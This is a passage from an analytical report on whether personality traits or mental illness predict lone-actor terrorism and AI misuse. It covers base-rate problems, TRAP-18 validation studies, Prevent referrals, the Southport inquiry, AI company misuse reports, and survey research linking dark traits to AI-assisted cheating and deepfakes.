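| Average number of indicators | Public | Lone actors |
|---|---|---|
| Background, ordinary questions | 5.63 | 5.66 |
| Recent events, ordinary questions | 5.30 | 3.23 |
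| Background, sensitive questions | 0.41 | 1.35 |
| Recent events, sensitive questions | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| Exposure to extremism | 0.72 | 2.66 |

Attackers and the public differed little on ordinary background questions, such as those about unemployment and childhood bullying. Recent troubles appeared more often in the public's answers than in the data on attackers, probably in part because journalists seldom record small ones, such as a friend breaking a promise. The sensitive questions separated the groups much better. Attackers more often had, for example, criminal convictions, a stated desire to hurt others, access to a stockpile of weapons and contact with extremists, and most of these indicators concern conduct.

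Conduct, like a diagnosis, is a useful predictor only if it is very rare among harmless people. Of the 706 members of the public who answered the sensitive questions directly, 12.8 per cent had expressed a desire to hurt others and 7.1 per cent had searched online for extremist material. Even if every attacker had expressed a desire to hurt others, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 100 divided by 12.8, or about 8.

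### What a model can learn from a few hundred attackers

A machine-learning model could in principle learn which traits overlap and weight them accordingly, but it would need many examples, and there are very few lone actors. Models trained on so few cases usually overfit, which means they learn accidental features of those cases and then fail on new ones.

The records on the 125 lone actors cover more than 200 variables. Even if 200 variables had no connection with terrorism, a conventional test of statistical significance, which wrongly flags about 1 unrelated variable in 20, would still pick out about ten of them. With so many variables, a flexible model can also find a combination that, by coincidence, fits all 125 attackers and hardly anyone in the comparison sample, but there is no reason to expect the next attacker to fit it.

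Testing the model is also hard, because ordinary research samples are far too small to show that a classifier's false alarm rate is low enough for this job. Even if the model flagged none of the 2,108 members of the public, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 1 in 700 by the standard calculation. At that rate, it would wrongly flag more than 140,000 people among 100 million users.

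### From personality tests to terrorist data mining

Meehl and Rosen (1955) addressed the base-rate problem in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. By their standard, a test that clinicians use to classify patients is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. In the illustrative example, a company that assumed nobody would attack would be wrong about 20 users, while the 99 per cent test would be wrong about a million, so the test fails this standard. The standard treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally serious, but a company may reasonably accept many false alarms for each attack it prevents if its response to an alarm is mild.

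The same reasoning entered political debate after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American agencies took an interest in data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of records to predict what people will do. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argued that data mining could not find terrorists. Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM, and Harper worked on information policy at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They too used a medical example. If 300 million Americans took a 99 per cent accurate test for a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, the test would correctly identify 297,000 people who have it and send nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy.

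Their other main argument was that terrorism provides too little training data. Retailers have millions of purchases to learn from and banks have thousands of frauds a year, but there were only one or two major terrorist attacks every few years, each planned differently. Jonas and Harper gave the example of Hank Asher, the owner of a data company, who searched American records just after the September 11 attacks for people with characteristics he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. He found 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. That is one in 240, much higher than the rates above, but Asher chose the characteristics when the hijackers' identities and methods were already known, and more than 99 per cent of the names were still wrong.

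Jonas and Harper preferred to start from known suspects and follow their connections. Two of the September 11 hijackers were on a government watchlist before the attacks, and one was in the San Diego telephone directory.

Other critics produced larger numbers, partly because they counted different things. Schneier, in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, counted events such as emails and phone calls. With a trillion events a year, ten real plots and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, he calculated a billion false alarms per plot. Sageman counted people, and The Intercept (2017) quotes an estimate that catching all 22 jihadist terrorists in one example would mean jailing 250,000 Muslims by mistake. Munk's (2017) literature review, *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, gives the figure in its title as a possible upper value. The difference between counting events and counting people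 matters for a chatbot company too, because a classifier that scores every message has many more chances to falsely flag the same person than one that scores each account once.

These calculations use assumed error rates, and there is little evidence from programs in actual use. When the Senate Judiciary Committee asked for such evidence, Harper (2007) answered that secrecy made it hard to tell which programs used data mining, let alone whether it worked.

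### What the defenders replied

Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, gave the committee a detailed reply to Jonas and Harper. Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, accepted their arithmetic and gave the example of a classifier that is 99.9 per cent accurate. If it were used to find 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people, it would flag about 100 innocent people for each terrorist. But Taipale objected that nobody would build a system that made one pass through the whole population and then punished everyone it flagged.

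Taipale's first defence was "lift", the increase in the rate of true cases among the people a system selects. Security staff have limited time, so any appreciable lift helps them spend it better. This is a fair point about triage, and Taipale noted that Jonas had earlier called data mining useful for deciding which of many suspects to pursue first. Clemmow and colleagues likewise think statistical scoring may be most useful for setting priorities when there are many cases and few staff. But the benefit depends on the size of the lift, which for a diagnosis is 1.4. That cut the reviewers' wait for one attacker from fourteen years to ten.

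Taipale argued that a system could make up for the shortage of training data by learning from the steps that come before an attack, such as identity theft, buying weapons, attending a training camp or watching a target. These steps happen more often than attacks do, and separate models for each could feed into a combined judgement. This is a good answer to Jonas and Harper, but these steps are all conduct, so it doesn't help a model built on personality or diagnosis.

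The most important reply is that screening in stages can keep the rarity of attackers from being an overwhelming obstacle. A quick test narrows the population, and a more careful one is then used only on the people who remain. In the illustrative example, the 99 per cent test leaves a million harmless users and nearly all 20 attackers. A second test of the same quality would leave 10,000 harmless users, and a third would leave 100, so about 1 flag in 6 would be right.

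That result holds only if the tests make their mistakes independently. Three classifiers that read the same chat would probably misjudge many of the same people, such as novelists and researchers who ask about violence, so a later stage needs new information. Taipale also relied on links between plotters to recover terrorists whom an early stage had missed, and a lone actor has few such links. A trait that predicts attacks weakly does so at any stage. If the company used diagnosis to narrow down the million people flagged by the 99 per cent test, it would clear 710,000 harmless users but also 12 of the 20 attackers.

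## What do threat assessors look at instead of profiles, and does it work?

Threat assessors look for signs that a particular person is preparing to attack, such as a stated plan, a new weapon or a visit to the target. Some of these signs are much rarer among harmless people than a diagnosis is, which makes them more useful. But researchers have tested the method almost entirely on cases whose outcome they already knew, so how well it predicts attacks is unknown.

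### From the person to the plan

In a study for the US Secret Service, *Assassination in the United States*, Fein and Vossekuil (1999) examined all 83 people known to have attacked a prominent public figure in the country since 1949, or approached one intending to attack. They found no accurate profile of an assassin. *Preventing Assassination*, an official summary of the project, describes men and women of widely varying ages, education, work histories and marital status.

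The attackers were more alike in their behavior than in their profiles. They moved from an idea to an attack by choosing a target and planning, and other people could often have noticed. In extracts on Good Authority, a political science website, Fein and Vossekuil call it narrow and inaccurate to sort assassins into the political and the "deranged".

An investigator assessing a worrying letter would therefore check whether the writer has picked a target, bought a gun or looked up the target's schedule, rather than whether the writer resembles earlier assassins. The writer's behavior can change within a week, whereas a diagnosis or a personality score rarely does.

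Like much of the research on mental illness, the study lacks a comparison group. More than 40 per cent of the 83 people had taken an interest in assassination beforehand, but Fein and Vossekuil did not study people who take the same interest and never approach a politician.

### The main warning signs

The best-known conduct signal is leakage, in which a person reveals a plan to attack, for example in a boast to a friend, a diary entry or an online post. A direct threat, by contrast, is sent to the target or the police. Someone who means to succeed has a reason not to warn the victim, but may still confide in a friend.

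Fixation is a growing preoccupation with a person or cause that starts to crowd out work and relationships. Many people have intense interests, so assessors look more at how the preoccupation grows and what it damages than at its subject.

Identification means someone has begun to see himself as a soldier for a cause or a successor to earlier attackers. He might copy their clothes or slogans.

Acquiring weapons matters most when it fits a grievance or a target. Rehearsal means practising part of the attack, such as walking the route or testing a device. Assessors often group both under "pathway", which covers research, planning and preparation.

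Gill, Horgan and Deckert's 2014 study of 119 lone actors explains why assessors put so much faith in leakage. Other people knew about the attacker's grievance in 82 per cent of cases and his extremist ideology in 79 per cent. In 64 per cent, he had told family or friends that he intended to do something.

Those percentages are estimates of sensitivity. They leave out everybody who said similar things and didn't attack, so they can't be used to calculate specificity or positive predictive value. Friends may also think of a remark as a warning only after an attack. The people who heard these remarks knew the speaker, so they could compare what he said with how he usually talked. A stranger, or a company reading a chat log, has less information for that comparison.

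### How TRAP-18 works

The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18) turns these signs into a checklist. The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy developed it for assessing people who have already come to the authorities' attention. It is a structured professional judgement tool, which means the assessor works through a fixed list of factors and then forms a judgement that isn't determined by a total score.

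Eight of the 18 items are "proximal warning behaviours", which suggest that an attack may be close. Pathway, fixation, identification, leakage and a directly communicated threat make up five of them. The others are:

- novel aggression, an act of violence unrelated to the planned attack, by which the person may be testing whether he can do it
- an energy burst, a sudden increase in activity connected with the target
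- last resort, evidence that the person believes he has run out of time or of alternatives to violence

The ten "distal characteristics" concern the person's longer history, and mental disorder is one of them. Four others are a personal grievance combined with moral outrage, an ideology that justifies violence, failure to join an extremist group, and dependence on an online community. The remaining five are thwarted ambitions at work, failure to form lasting sexual relationships, changes in thinking and emotion, a history of criminal violence, and creativity in planning.

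In TRAP-18, even one warning behaviour calls for active case management, while distal characteristics alone call only for monitoring. A diagnosis counts as a distal characteristic, so it does not trigger an intervention on its own.

Because the list mixes conduct with traits, a good result for the whole tool would not show that the conduct items alone produced it. Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, cite a meta-analysis by Wolfowicz and colleagues in which psychological and personality factors explained extremism better than sociodemographic characteristics did. That is a reason not to dismiss psychology entirely. But outperforming social background is an easy test, and the result does not show that personality information improves an assessment once the assessor knows about a threat or a weapon.

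### What the validation studies tested

Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues reviewed the evidence on terrorism risk tools for the Campbell Collaboration. They searched for studies up to the end of 2021 and found 20, which covered six tools. Thirteen of the studies were on TRAP-18. All 20 were retrospective, meaning that assessors never rated a group of people and then waited to see who attacked.

Many of the TRAP-18 studies only checked whether known attackers showed the items on the list. In a sample of 22 terrorists, more than half showed 13 of the 18 items. Another study, of 125 lone actors, found that most of the distal characteristics came before the warning behaviours. Neither result shows that the list can distinguish attackers from other people.

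Four studies came closer by comparing the scores of people who had committed extremist violence with those of at-risk people who had not. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues converted the results into correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Sample | People | Correlation between score and violence |
|---|---|---|
| Islamist extremists | 80 | 0.64 |
| Far-right extremists | 58 | 0.65 |
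| Homeless people with severe mental illness | 44 | 0.82 |
| Extremists of various kinds | 56 | 0.21 |
| All four combined | 238 | 0.62 |

The combined figure is suspiciously high. The reviewers point out that established tools for general violence reach about 0.4 to 0.5 after decades of testing. The confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 0.79, and the four results differ from one another far more than chance would explain. The sample of homeless people included only two who had committed extremist violence. It is still informative about diagnosis, because all 44 people had a severe mental illness and illness alone could not have picked out those two.

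Most of the TRAP-18 studies also relied on public sources, so they risk the same reporting bias as the newspaper-based studies of mental illness. Brugh and colleagues tried to score 77 Islamist cases from public information and could not score about half of the items in a typical case.

Results for individual items were less clear. One study compared lone actors who carried out their attacks with others whose attacks were thwarted. Five items differed between the groups, but two were more common in the thwarted group. The comparison was a poor test because a man the police arrest on his way to an attack is as dangerous as one who gets through.

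The study of Islamist extremists reported an area under the curve of 0.88, which means a randomly chosen attacker has an 88 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-attacker. Guessing would give 50 per cent. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an assessor could choose a cut-off that catches about 80 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags about 20 per cent of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 4. Among 1,000 known extremists of whom 10 will attack, the tool would flag 8 attackers and 198 other people, so about 4 per cent of its flags would be right. The flags might help a police team decide whom to visit first.

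This research does not provide actual false alarm rates. The only study in the review that reported sensitivity and specificity compared types of attackers with one another, so it could not show how often non-attackers would be flagged. No study in the review tested the final judgement of low, moderate or high risk that structured tools are supposed to help professionals make.

Professionals using the same tool may not agree with each other. Two experienced researchers applied the ERG22+, another extremism tool, to 50 cases and reached a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Thirty-three trained practitioners reached 0.47 on one case and 0.59 on another. Agreement was higher with a German checklist, at 0.80 among eight practitioners.

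Other recent assessments are more favourable. *Seeing through Troubled Water* (2025) concludes that TRAP-18 and a second behavioural tool, LATERAN-IT, seem capable of identifying people who are planning terrorist violence, although it calls for more validation. Meloy goes further in Justice Trends' *Mitigating the threat of targeted violence* and calls TRAP-18's predictive validity "promising". The disagreement is partly about the word "predictive". TRAP-18 has separated known attackers from known non-attackers in several small samples, but the Campbell reviewers reserve the word for forecasts made before the outcome, and they found none. Their definition is the relevant one for anyone who has to act on a score. The reviewers advise against relying on any of these tools alone for important security decisions, but accept that the tools are useful checklists.

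### How common the warning signs are

Clemmow and colleagues' survey also covered several signs that threat assessors look for. The last column below gives the likelihood ratio each sign would have if every attacker showed it.

| Sign | Share of the public | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged with an extremist group's propaganda | 19.6% | 5 |
| Engaged with material about lone-actor terrorists | 18.7% | 5 |
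| Engaged with propaganda by lone-actor terrorists, such as manifestos | 11.9% | 8 |
| Interacted with extremists online | 10.9% | 9 |
| Had access to a stockpile of weapons | 3.3% | 30 |

Interest in earlier attackers is a poor signal. In this part of the survey, only the two items about lone-actor terrorists did not reliably separate attackers from the public. Many people read a killer's manifesto because it is in the news, so reading it should not by itself count as identification with the killer.

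Even knowing that a user has a stockpile of weapons would not help a company much in identifying attackers. A ratio of 30 raises the illustrative risk from 1 in 5 million to about 1 in 170,000. That is a much larger increase than the ratio of 1.4 for a diagnosis produces, but nearly everyone with a stockpile is still harmless.

Leakage has a similar problem. In the survey, 7.8 per cent of people had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence, and 22.6 per cent knew of someone with an extremist ideology. If 7.8 per cent of adults had witnessed a threat in a country with 50 million adults, nearly four million people would have one to report. Several people may have heard the same threat, and some may have read the questions loosely. For example, 3.7 per cent said that the extremist they knew of had committed an act of extremist violence, which is hard to believe. But even a tenth as many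 reports, nearly 400,000, would be more than any police force could investigate.

Assessors would reply that they never rely on one sign. They would treat a man who has named a victim, bought a knife and visited the victim's street differently from a man who has done only one of these things. This is reasonable, and combinations of such specific acts are probably very rare among harmless people, but the survey results give each sign separately, so they do not show how rare.

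### Ten thousand referrals

Prevent, the British government's programme to stop people from being drawn into terrorism, relies on teachers, doctors, social workers and others across the country to notice warning signs and refer people who worry them. According to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), specialist police officers assess each referral and decide whether to send it to Channel, a panel of local agencies that can offer support.

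STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high* reports 10,293 referrals of 9,957 people in the year to September 2025, 39 per cent more than the year before. Children aged 11 to 15 made up 36 per cent of them. More than half of the referrals involved no identified ideology, and Channel took on only 7 per cent of those, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The Children's Commissioner for England found that 79 per cent of 4,715 referrals of children in 2024–25 closed without progressing through the programme.

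Most referrals therefore lead to no support from Channel. Not all of these are false alarms, because some of the children needed a different kind of help and officials can close a case by mistake. A case that reaches Channel does not prove that the person was a threat either, because nobody knows what they would have done without support.

England and Wales have about 60 million people, so at the illustrative rate of 1 in 5 million, about 12 of them would attack in a year. If professionals referred half of those 12, six of the 9,957 people referred would be future attackers, or about 1 in 1,700, and a referral would have a likelihood ratio of roughly 3,000. If they referred only one of the 12, the ratio would still be about 500. Referrals based on worrying behaviour could therefore be hundreds of times more informative than a diagnosis and still be wrong about almost everyone referred. That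 error rate may be tolerable for a programme that offers mentoring and careers advice with the person's consent.

### The Southport attacker

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a children's dance and yoga class in Southport, in north-west England. One of his schools had referred him to Prevent three times. Each time, the police closed the case without sending it to Channel. The Southport Inquiry (2026) concluded that all three referrals should have gone to Channel.

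The warning signs were specific. According to The Political Quarterly, he was first referred after he searched the internet for school massacres and admitted he had taken a knife to his former school many times to stab someone. In December 2019, when he was 13, he went back to that school with weapons, intending to kill a particular pupil, and attacked another pupil with a hockey stick. In March 2022 the police found him on a bus with a knife. He told them he had wanted to stab someone and admitted he had thought about using poison.

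The Southport Inquiry found that proper knowledge of this history would have led to his arrest that day. The police would probably then have searched his home and discovered the seeds he had bought to make ricin, a lethal poison. The main failure came after teachers had noticed the warning signs and reported them. Agencies lost or failed to share much of what they knew, and each tended to assume that another was responsible for dealing with the danger he posed.

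Psychological information made the failure worse. Several agencies explained away his violence as a result of his suspected, and later diagnosed, autism, and the police attributed the incident on the bus to a bad mental health episode. The inquiry rejects any general link between autism and violence, but finds that autism increased the risk in his case because it contributed to his sense of grievance and his inability to let a slight go. A psychological label can therefore lead professionals to miss a real threat, as well as to raise a false alarm, if they treat it as an explanation and stop looking at what the person is doing.

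The case looks easier in hindsight than it was, because an inquiry into one murderer does not count the other teenagers who carried knives, searched for atrocities and never killed anybody. Professionals naturally refer more people after a miss like this. Counter Terror Business' *Prevent referrals at record levels* reports that referrals between the attack and the end of March 2025 were 34 per cent higher than in the same period a year earlier, although the Home Office says it cannot attribute the trend directly to Southport. More referrals may catch another attacker, but they also leave officers with less time for each case.

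### What is left for mental illness

ASIS International reports that about 36 per cent of people referred to Prevent have at least one mental health or neurodivergent condition. The Home Office sees this as a reason to involve health professionals in Channel. A Channel panel can include mental health staff alongside police, teachers and social services. It can offer support only to people who consent, or whose parents consent if they are under 18.

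In threat assessment, a diagnosis helps to decide what to do about someone whose conduct has already caused concern. Suppose a man threatens a neighbour after he stops taking medication for delusions about that neighbour. His illness helps to explain the threat, and getting him back into treatment may be the best way to protect them both. A threat assessor would have no reason to assess another man with the same diagnosis who had threatened nobody. Clemmow and colleagues make a related distinction between whether a factor is present and whether it is relevant. A problem too common among the public to help find attackers may still be central to understanding one person.

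Involving clinicians does not guarantee that anyone will manage the danger. Prevent Watch's *Prevent Learning Review*, from a group that opposes the programme, notes that the Southport attacker was up for assessment by a joint police and health service hub the day after his first referral. A separate forensic mental health service for children also had his case, but closed it in March 2020 without a structured assessment of the risk he posed to others.

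## Who misuses AI, and do personality or mental health predict it?

Most of the misusers that AI companies have publicly described belong to groups that run scams, break into computers or spread propaganda. The companies report what these people did but say almost nothing about their personalities or mental health. Psychologists have studied personality and AI misuse directly, but mainly by asking students whether they cheat and members of the public whether they would make sexual deepfakes. Their answers correlated modestly with dishonest and self-centred traits.

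### Who the companies catch

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains seven detailed cases. Two are scam networks, four are covert influence operations, and one is a small set of accounts, probably in China, that collected information about Americans and drafted emails to state officials.

The fake dating service for Indonesian men operated much like an ordinary office. It had departments with names such as "Lead Generation" and "Reception Team", and its workers used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. Daily reports included estimates of how much money they could still take from each victim. Some users told ChatGPT that they were scam workers, for example by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. The other network posed as at least six law firms and offered to recover money that people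 had lost to earlier scams.

OpenAI thinks both networks very likely operated from Cambodia, where Amnesty International has documented forced labour in scam compounds. Some of the people typing the messages may be forced to do it, in which case their personalities would not explain why they do it.

State-linked operations can be much larger. One ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement described a campaign against government critics that involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian operation. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently had no idea who employed them. A profile of those employees would therefore describe people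 doing honest research.

Anthropic reports a similar mixture. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) covers a large extortion operation, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The company's September 2026 report covers the nine months to August. CyberScoop's coverage of that report highlights a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for breaking into software.

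The largest count covers hacking and comes from Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which examines 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* reports that Anthropic recorded 13,873 malicious actions, or about 17 per account. About two-thirds of the accounts used AI to prepare for attacks. Anthropic therefore had plenty of evidence about these users' conduct.

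Lone individuals do appear in the reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists "politically motivated individuals" alongside spyware vendors, criminals and state-sponsored groups. According to WDBO, the company also warned that one person can now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier. If AI lets one person do the work of a team, people acting alone may become a larger share of misusers. But the research on lone actors is about violence, so it may not tell us much about someone who sells ransomware.

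### What the threat reports leave out

These reports cover only some of the people who were caught. Anthropic warns that the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel ones and "aren't typical misuse." The report has 37 pages on hacking and four on scams, which probably reflects what Anthropic's investigators found interesting more than how often each occurs. Anthropic also chose the 832 hacking accounts because it knew enough about them to classify their techniques, and it left out other hackers it banned in the same year.

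How companies detect misuse also affects whom they catch. OpenAI said in an October 2025 report that it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. A careful person who asks a few questions and leaves may show no such pattern, unlike twenty accounts that post the same propaganda during Chinese office hours. Organised groups could therefore be overrepresented among the people companies catch.

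Even complete reports could not show whether any psychological trait is more common among misusers, because they include no comparison group of harmless users.

### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

More information is available about the psychology of a few people who used a chatbot before a violent attack, because police and journalists investigated their lives. The best-known cases are American, apart from the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada.

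On 1 January 2025 a US Army soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and the fireworks and fuel he had packed into it exploded. Seven other people suffered minor injuries. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against illegal activity. An FBI official said he had been struggling with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). That is fairly good evidence about him, but it does not show that PTSD predicts attacks. PTSD was less common in Corner, Gill and Mason's sample of 153 attackers than among the public.

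In May 2025 a 25-year-old man blew himself up outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and injured four other people. Federal investigators said he had researched explosives using an AI chat program, which they did not name. The FBI referred to his "nihilistic ideation", which describes his view of life and is not a diagnosis. Prosecutors charged another man with supplying him chemicals, so he may not have been a lone actor under a strict definition.

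Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over shootings in the state, the best known of which killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The state's attorney general has said that ChatGPT answered the accused student's questions about guns and ammunition. Court papers from a custody dispute in his childhood mention medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The condition is common, and a ten-year-old court file is poor evidence of anyone's state of mind on the day of a shooting. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several states subpoenaed OpenAI about user safety in the same month as the lawsuit.

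The three men have no known diagnosis in common, and the soldier was 37, so the cases do not support a profile of a troubled young man who talks to a chatbot. Even if all three had some mental disorder, the true rate among attackers who use chatbots could still be as low as 29 per cent by the standard calculation for a sample of three. The lifetime rate among the public is about the same.

The publicised cases are also a biased sample. Police search a man's chat history after he has attacked somebody, and reporters are more likely to cover the case if the history contains something disturbing. Nobody writes about a veteran with PTSD who asks whether he can take fireworks across a state line and then harms nobody. The attackers' questions about weapons are a more promising signal than their mental health, but hunters, novelists and worried parents ask about weapons too.

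### Personality and cheating with AI

Psychologists who study AI misuse directly have mostly used two models of personality. HEXACO describes people by six broad traits: Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness to Experience. People who score high on Honesty-Humility tend to follow rules and avoid manipulating others for gain. The Dark Triad covers three narrower traits: narcissism (self-importance and a need for admiration), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate and deceive) and psychopathy (callousness, impulsiveness and lack of remorse). These questionnaires give everyone a score on each trait, so a high psychopathy score is not a psychiatric diagnosis.

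Greitemeyer and Kastenmüller (2023), in *HEXACO, the Dark Triad, and Chat GPT*, surveyed 283 students at an Austrian university in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. They showed the students a passage that ChatGPT had written about inflation and explained that using such text without acknowledgement was misconduct. The students then rated how willing they were to do it and estimated how much of a seminar paper they could imagine taking from AI, which averaged 18.5 per cent.

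Liang, Mao and Reiss (2025), in *Personality traits measured by the HEXACO personality inventory and the dark triad*, asked 864 students in China how often they had committed various kinds of academic misconduct with AI. This measure is closer to behaviour, but it is still self-reported.

| Correlation with | Intention to cheat (Austria) | Reported misconduct (China) |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | −0.27 | −0.38 |
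| Psychopathy | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Narcissism | 0.20 | 0.12 |

In both studies, less honest and more callous students were more inclined to cheat, but the relationships were modest. Psychopathy accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in Austria and 14 per cent in China (the squares of the correlations).

The traits also overlap. In the Austrian study, Honesty-Humility correlated at −0.62 with Machiavellianism and −0.46 with psychopathy. All nine traits together explained only 13 per cent of the variation in students' intentions, and Honesty-Humility was the only one that still made a detectable difference when all nine were included. Greitemeyer and Kastenmüller explained 23 per cent by splitting the six HEXACO traits into 24 narrower ones, but a model with more variables always fits its own sample better. The usual correction for this lowers the two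 figures to about 10 and 16 per cent.

Other studies of students found similar links, though not always with the same traits. *The Dark Tetrad and academic dishonesty*, a systematic review, found only two studies of cheating with AI, one of which was the Austrian study. In the other, Sun and colleagues linked misconduct with AI to narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, each with a standardised coefficient of about 0.2, but not to Machiavellianism, which had one of the stronger correlations in China. The Decoder's *Students who cheat are more likely to use generative AI tools* reports on a survey of 504 art students that linked dark traits to academic dishonesty and to heavier use of AI. A classifier that treated heavy use as misuse would flag many legitimate users.

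None of this research measured diagnosed mental disorders. The closest measure was anxiety, which HEXACO treats as part of Emotionality. In Austria, more anxious students were slightly less willing to cheat, with a correlation of −0.13, and in China Emotionality had no relationship with misconduct. These results don't support the idea that distressed users are more likely to be dishonest, although an anxious temperament is not the same as an anxiety disorder.

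Cheating on a seminar paper also falls outside this report's definition of AI misuse, because it seldom harms anyone else the way fraud or violence does. The results would matter for a user-risk classifier only if the same traits predicted serious harm.

### Psychopathy and sexual deepfakes

Research on sexual deepfakes, which use AI to put a real person's face into pornography, is more relevant because these images have victims. In *Celebrity status, sex, and variation in psychopathy*, Fido, Rao and Harper asked 290 people in Britain to imagine that someone they found attractive had no interest in them. In the scenario, free software could make a realistic pornographic video of that person, and there was "absolutely no chance" of getting caught. Participants rated how likely they were to make the video, from 0 to 100 per cent.

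The average answer was about 12 per cent. Fido and colleagues measured four components of psychopathy, and their correlations with the answers ranged from 0.27 for the antisocial component to 0.45 for the interpersonal one, which covers flattery and manipulation. The 0.45 correlation is the highest in any of these studies. Participants' sex had a correlation of 0.32 with the answers, about as high as most of the psychopathy components, but that would not justify a company treating all its male users as suspects.

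The details changed in a second study of 364 people, which used different scenarios. When the analysis controlled for the other components, only the interpersonal component predicted willingness to make a deepfake in the first study, and only the antisocial component did in the second. A classifier built on the first result would have relied on the wrong component in the second study.

The antisocial component also includes items about past conduct, such as "I have tricked someone into giving me money." Someone who agrees with that item is reporting what they did, even if the questionnaire counts the answer towards a personality score. Some of the predictive power of "psychopathy" may therefore come from past conduct.

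Hollett surveyed 213 heterosexual men in Australia about dark personality traits, their willingness to make deepfake pornography, and how far they accepted myths that excuse rape or blame its victims. Attitudes that excuse harm may predict this willingness better than personality traits do, according to Edith Cowan University's summary, *Attitudes not personality may drive deepfake pornography creation*.

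### What a correlation is worth

The Austrian correlation of 0.24 between psychopathy and intention to cheat is too weak for a classifier that has to judge individual users. Differences in psychopathy account for only about 6% of the variation in intention, so a classifier could not reliably tell from a user's psychopathy score whether that user intends to cheat.

Suppose 1,000 students take both questionnaires, and the 100 with the strongest intention to cheat count as cases. A company flags the 100 with the highest psychopathy scores. If the two sets of scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, the groups overlap as follows.

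| | Top tenth for intention to cheat | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth for psychopathy | 19 | 81 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 81 | 819 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The psychopathy flag picks out 19 per cent of the cases and 9 per cent of the other students, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. Of the 100 students flagged, 19 are cases and 81 are false alarms. If psychopathy had no connection with cheating, 10 of the 100 would be expected to be cases by chance.

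With only 283 students, the true correlation could be from about 0.13 to 0.35, which gives a likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 2.8. The higher correlation of 0.37 found in China gives a ratio of about 3. These ratios are higher than the 1.4 for a psychiatric diagnosis among lone attackers, but still low.

The ratio would be higher for rarer and more serious misconduct, because a trait linked to misconduct is usually more common among the most extreme cases. For the most willing 1 student in 1,000, the same assumptions give a ratio of about 3. If that ratio also held for the 100,000 fraudsters among the company's 100 million users in the earlier example, the company would flag 10 million people, find about 31,000 of the fraudsters and miss the other 69,000. Roughly 1 flag in 320 would be right. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the company knows everyone's exact questionnaire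 score and that the trait predicts willingness to defraud a stranger as well as it predicts willingness to cheat in an essay.

### Willingness is not conduct

Most of these studies measured what people said they would do. Someone who reports a 12 per cent chance of making a deepfake in an imaginary situation may be more or less likely to make one in practice. The scenario supplied the software and the photographs and removed any risk of punishment. In real life, people have to find the tools, make the effort and risk being identified by the victim or the police.

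Psychopathy could predict behaviour much less well than it predicts intention. If intention had a correlation of 0.5 with later behaviour, and psychopathy affected behaviour only through intention, the Austrian correlation of 0.24 would fall to 0.12, and the likelihood ratio for the top tenth would fall from 2.1 to about 1.5.

Asking about past behaviour, as Liang and colleagues did, avoids this problem but creates another, because the same person reports both the trait and the misconduct. More candid students will admit to more of both, which alone can produce a correlation. Greitemeyer and Kastenmüller argue that such bias was small in their study because the HEXACO scales correlated only weakly with one another, and they would have correlated more strongly if everyone had tried to look good. But their students had little to lose by answering truthfully, while a professional fraudster has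 strong reasons to lie.

The Psychologist gives further reasons to doubt surveys of cheating with AI. Students may be less honest when their own university runs the survey, and those who volunteer may not be typical. People also disagree about which uses of a chatbot count as cheating, so a student who had ChatGPT tidy up a few sentences could answer yes or no.

None of the studies described here measured people's personality or mental health first and then observed who misused an AI system. Greitemeyer and Kastenmüller followed students over time in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Willingness to Use ChatGPT for Academic Cheating*, but they applied the theory of planned behaviour. That theory explains what people do by their attitudes, the social pressure on them and how much control they think they have, not by their personality.

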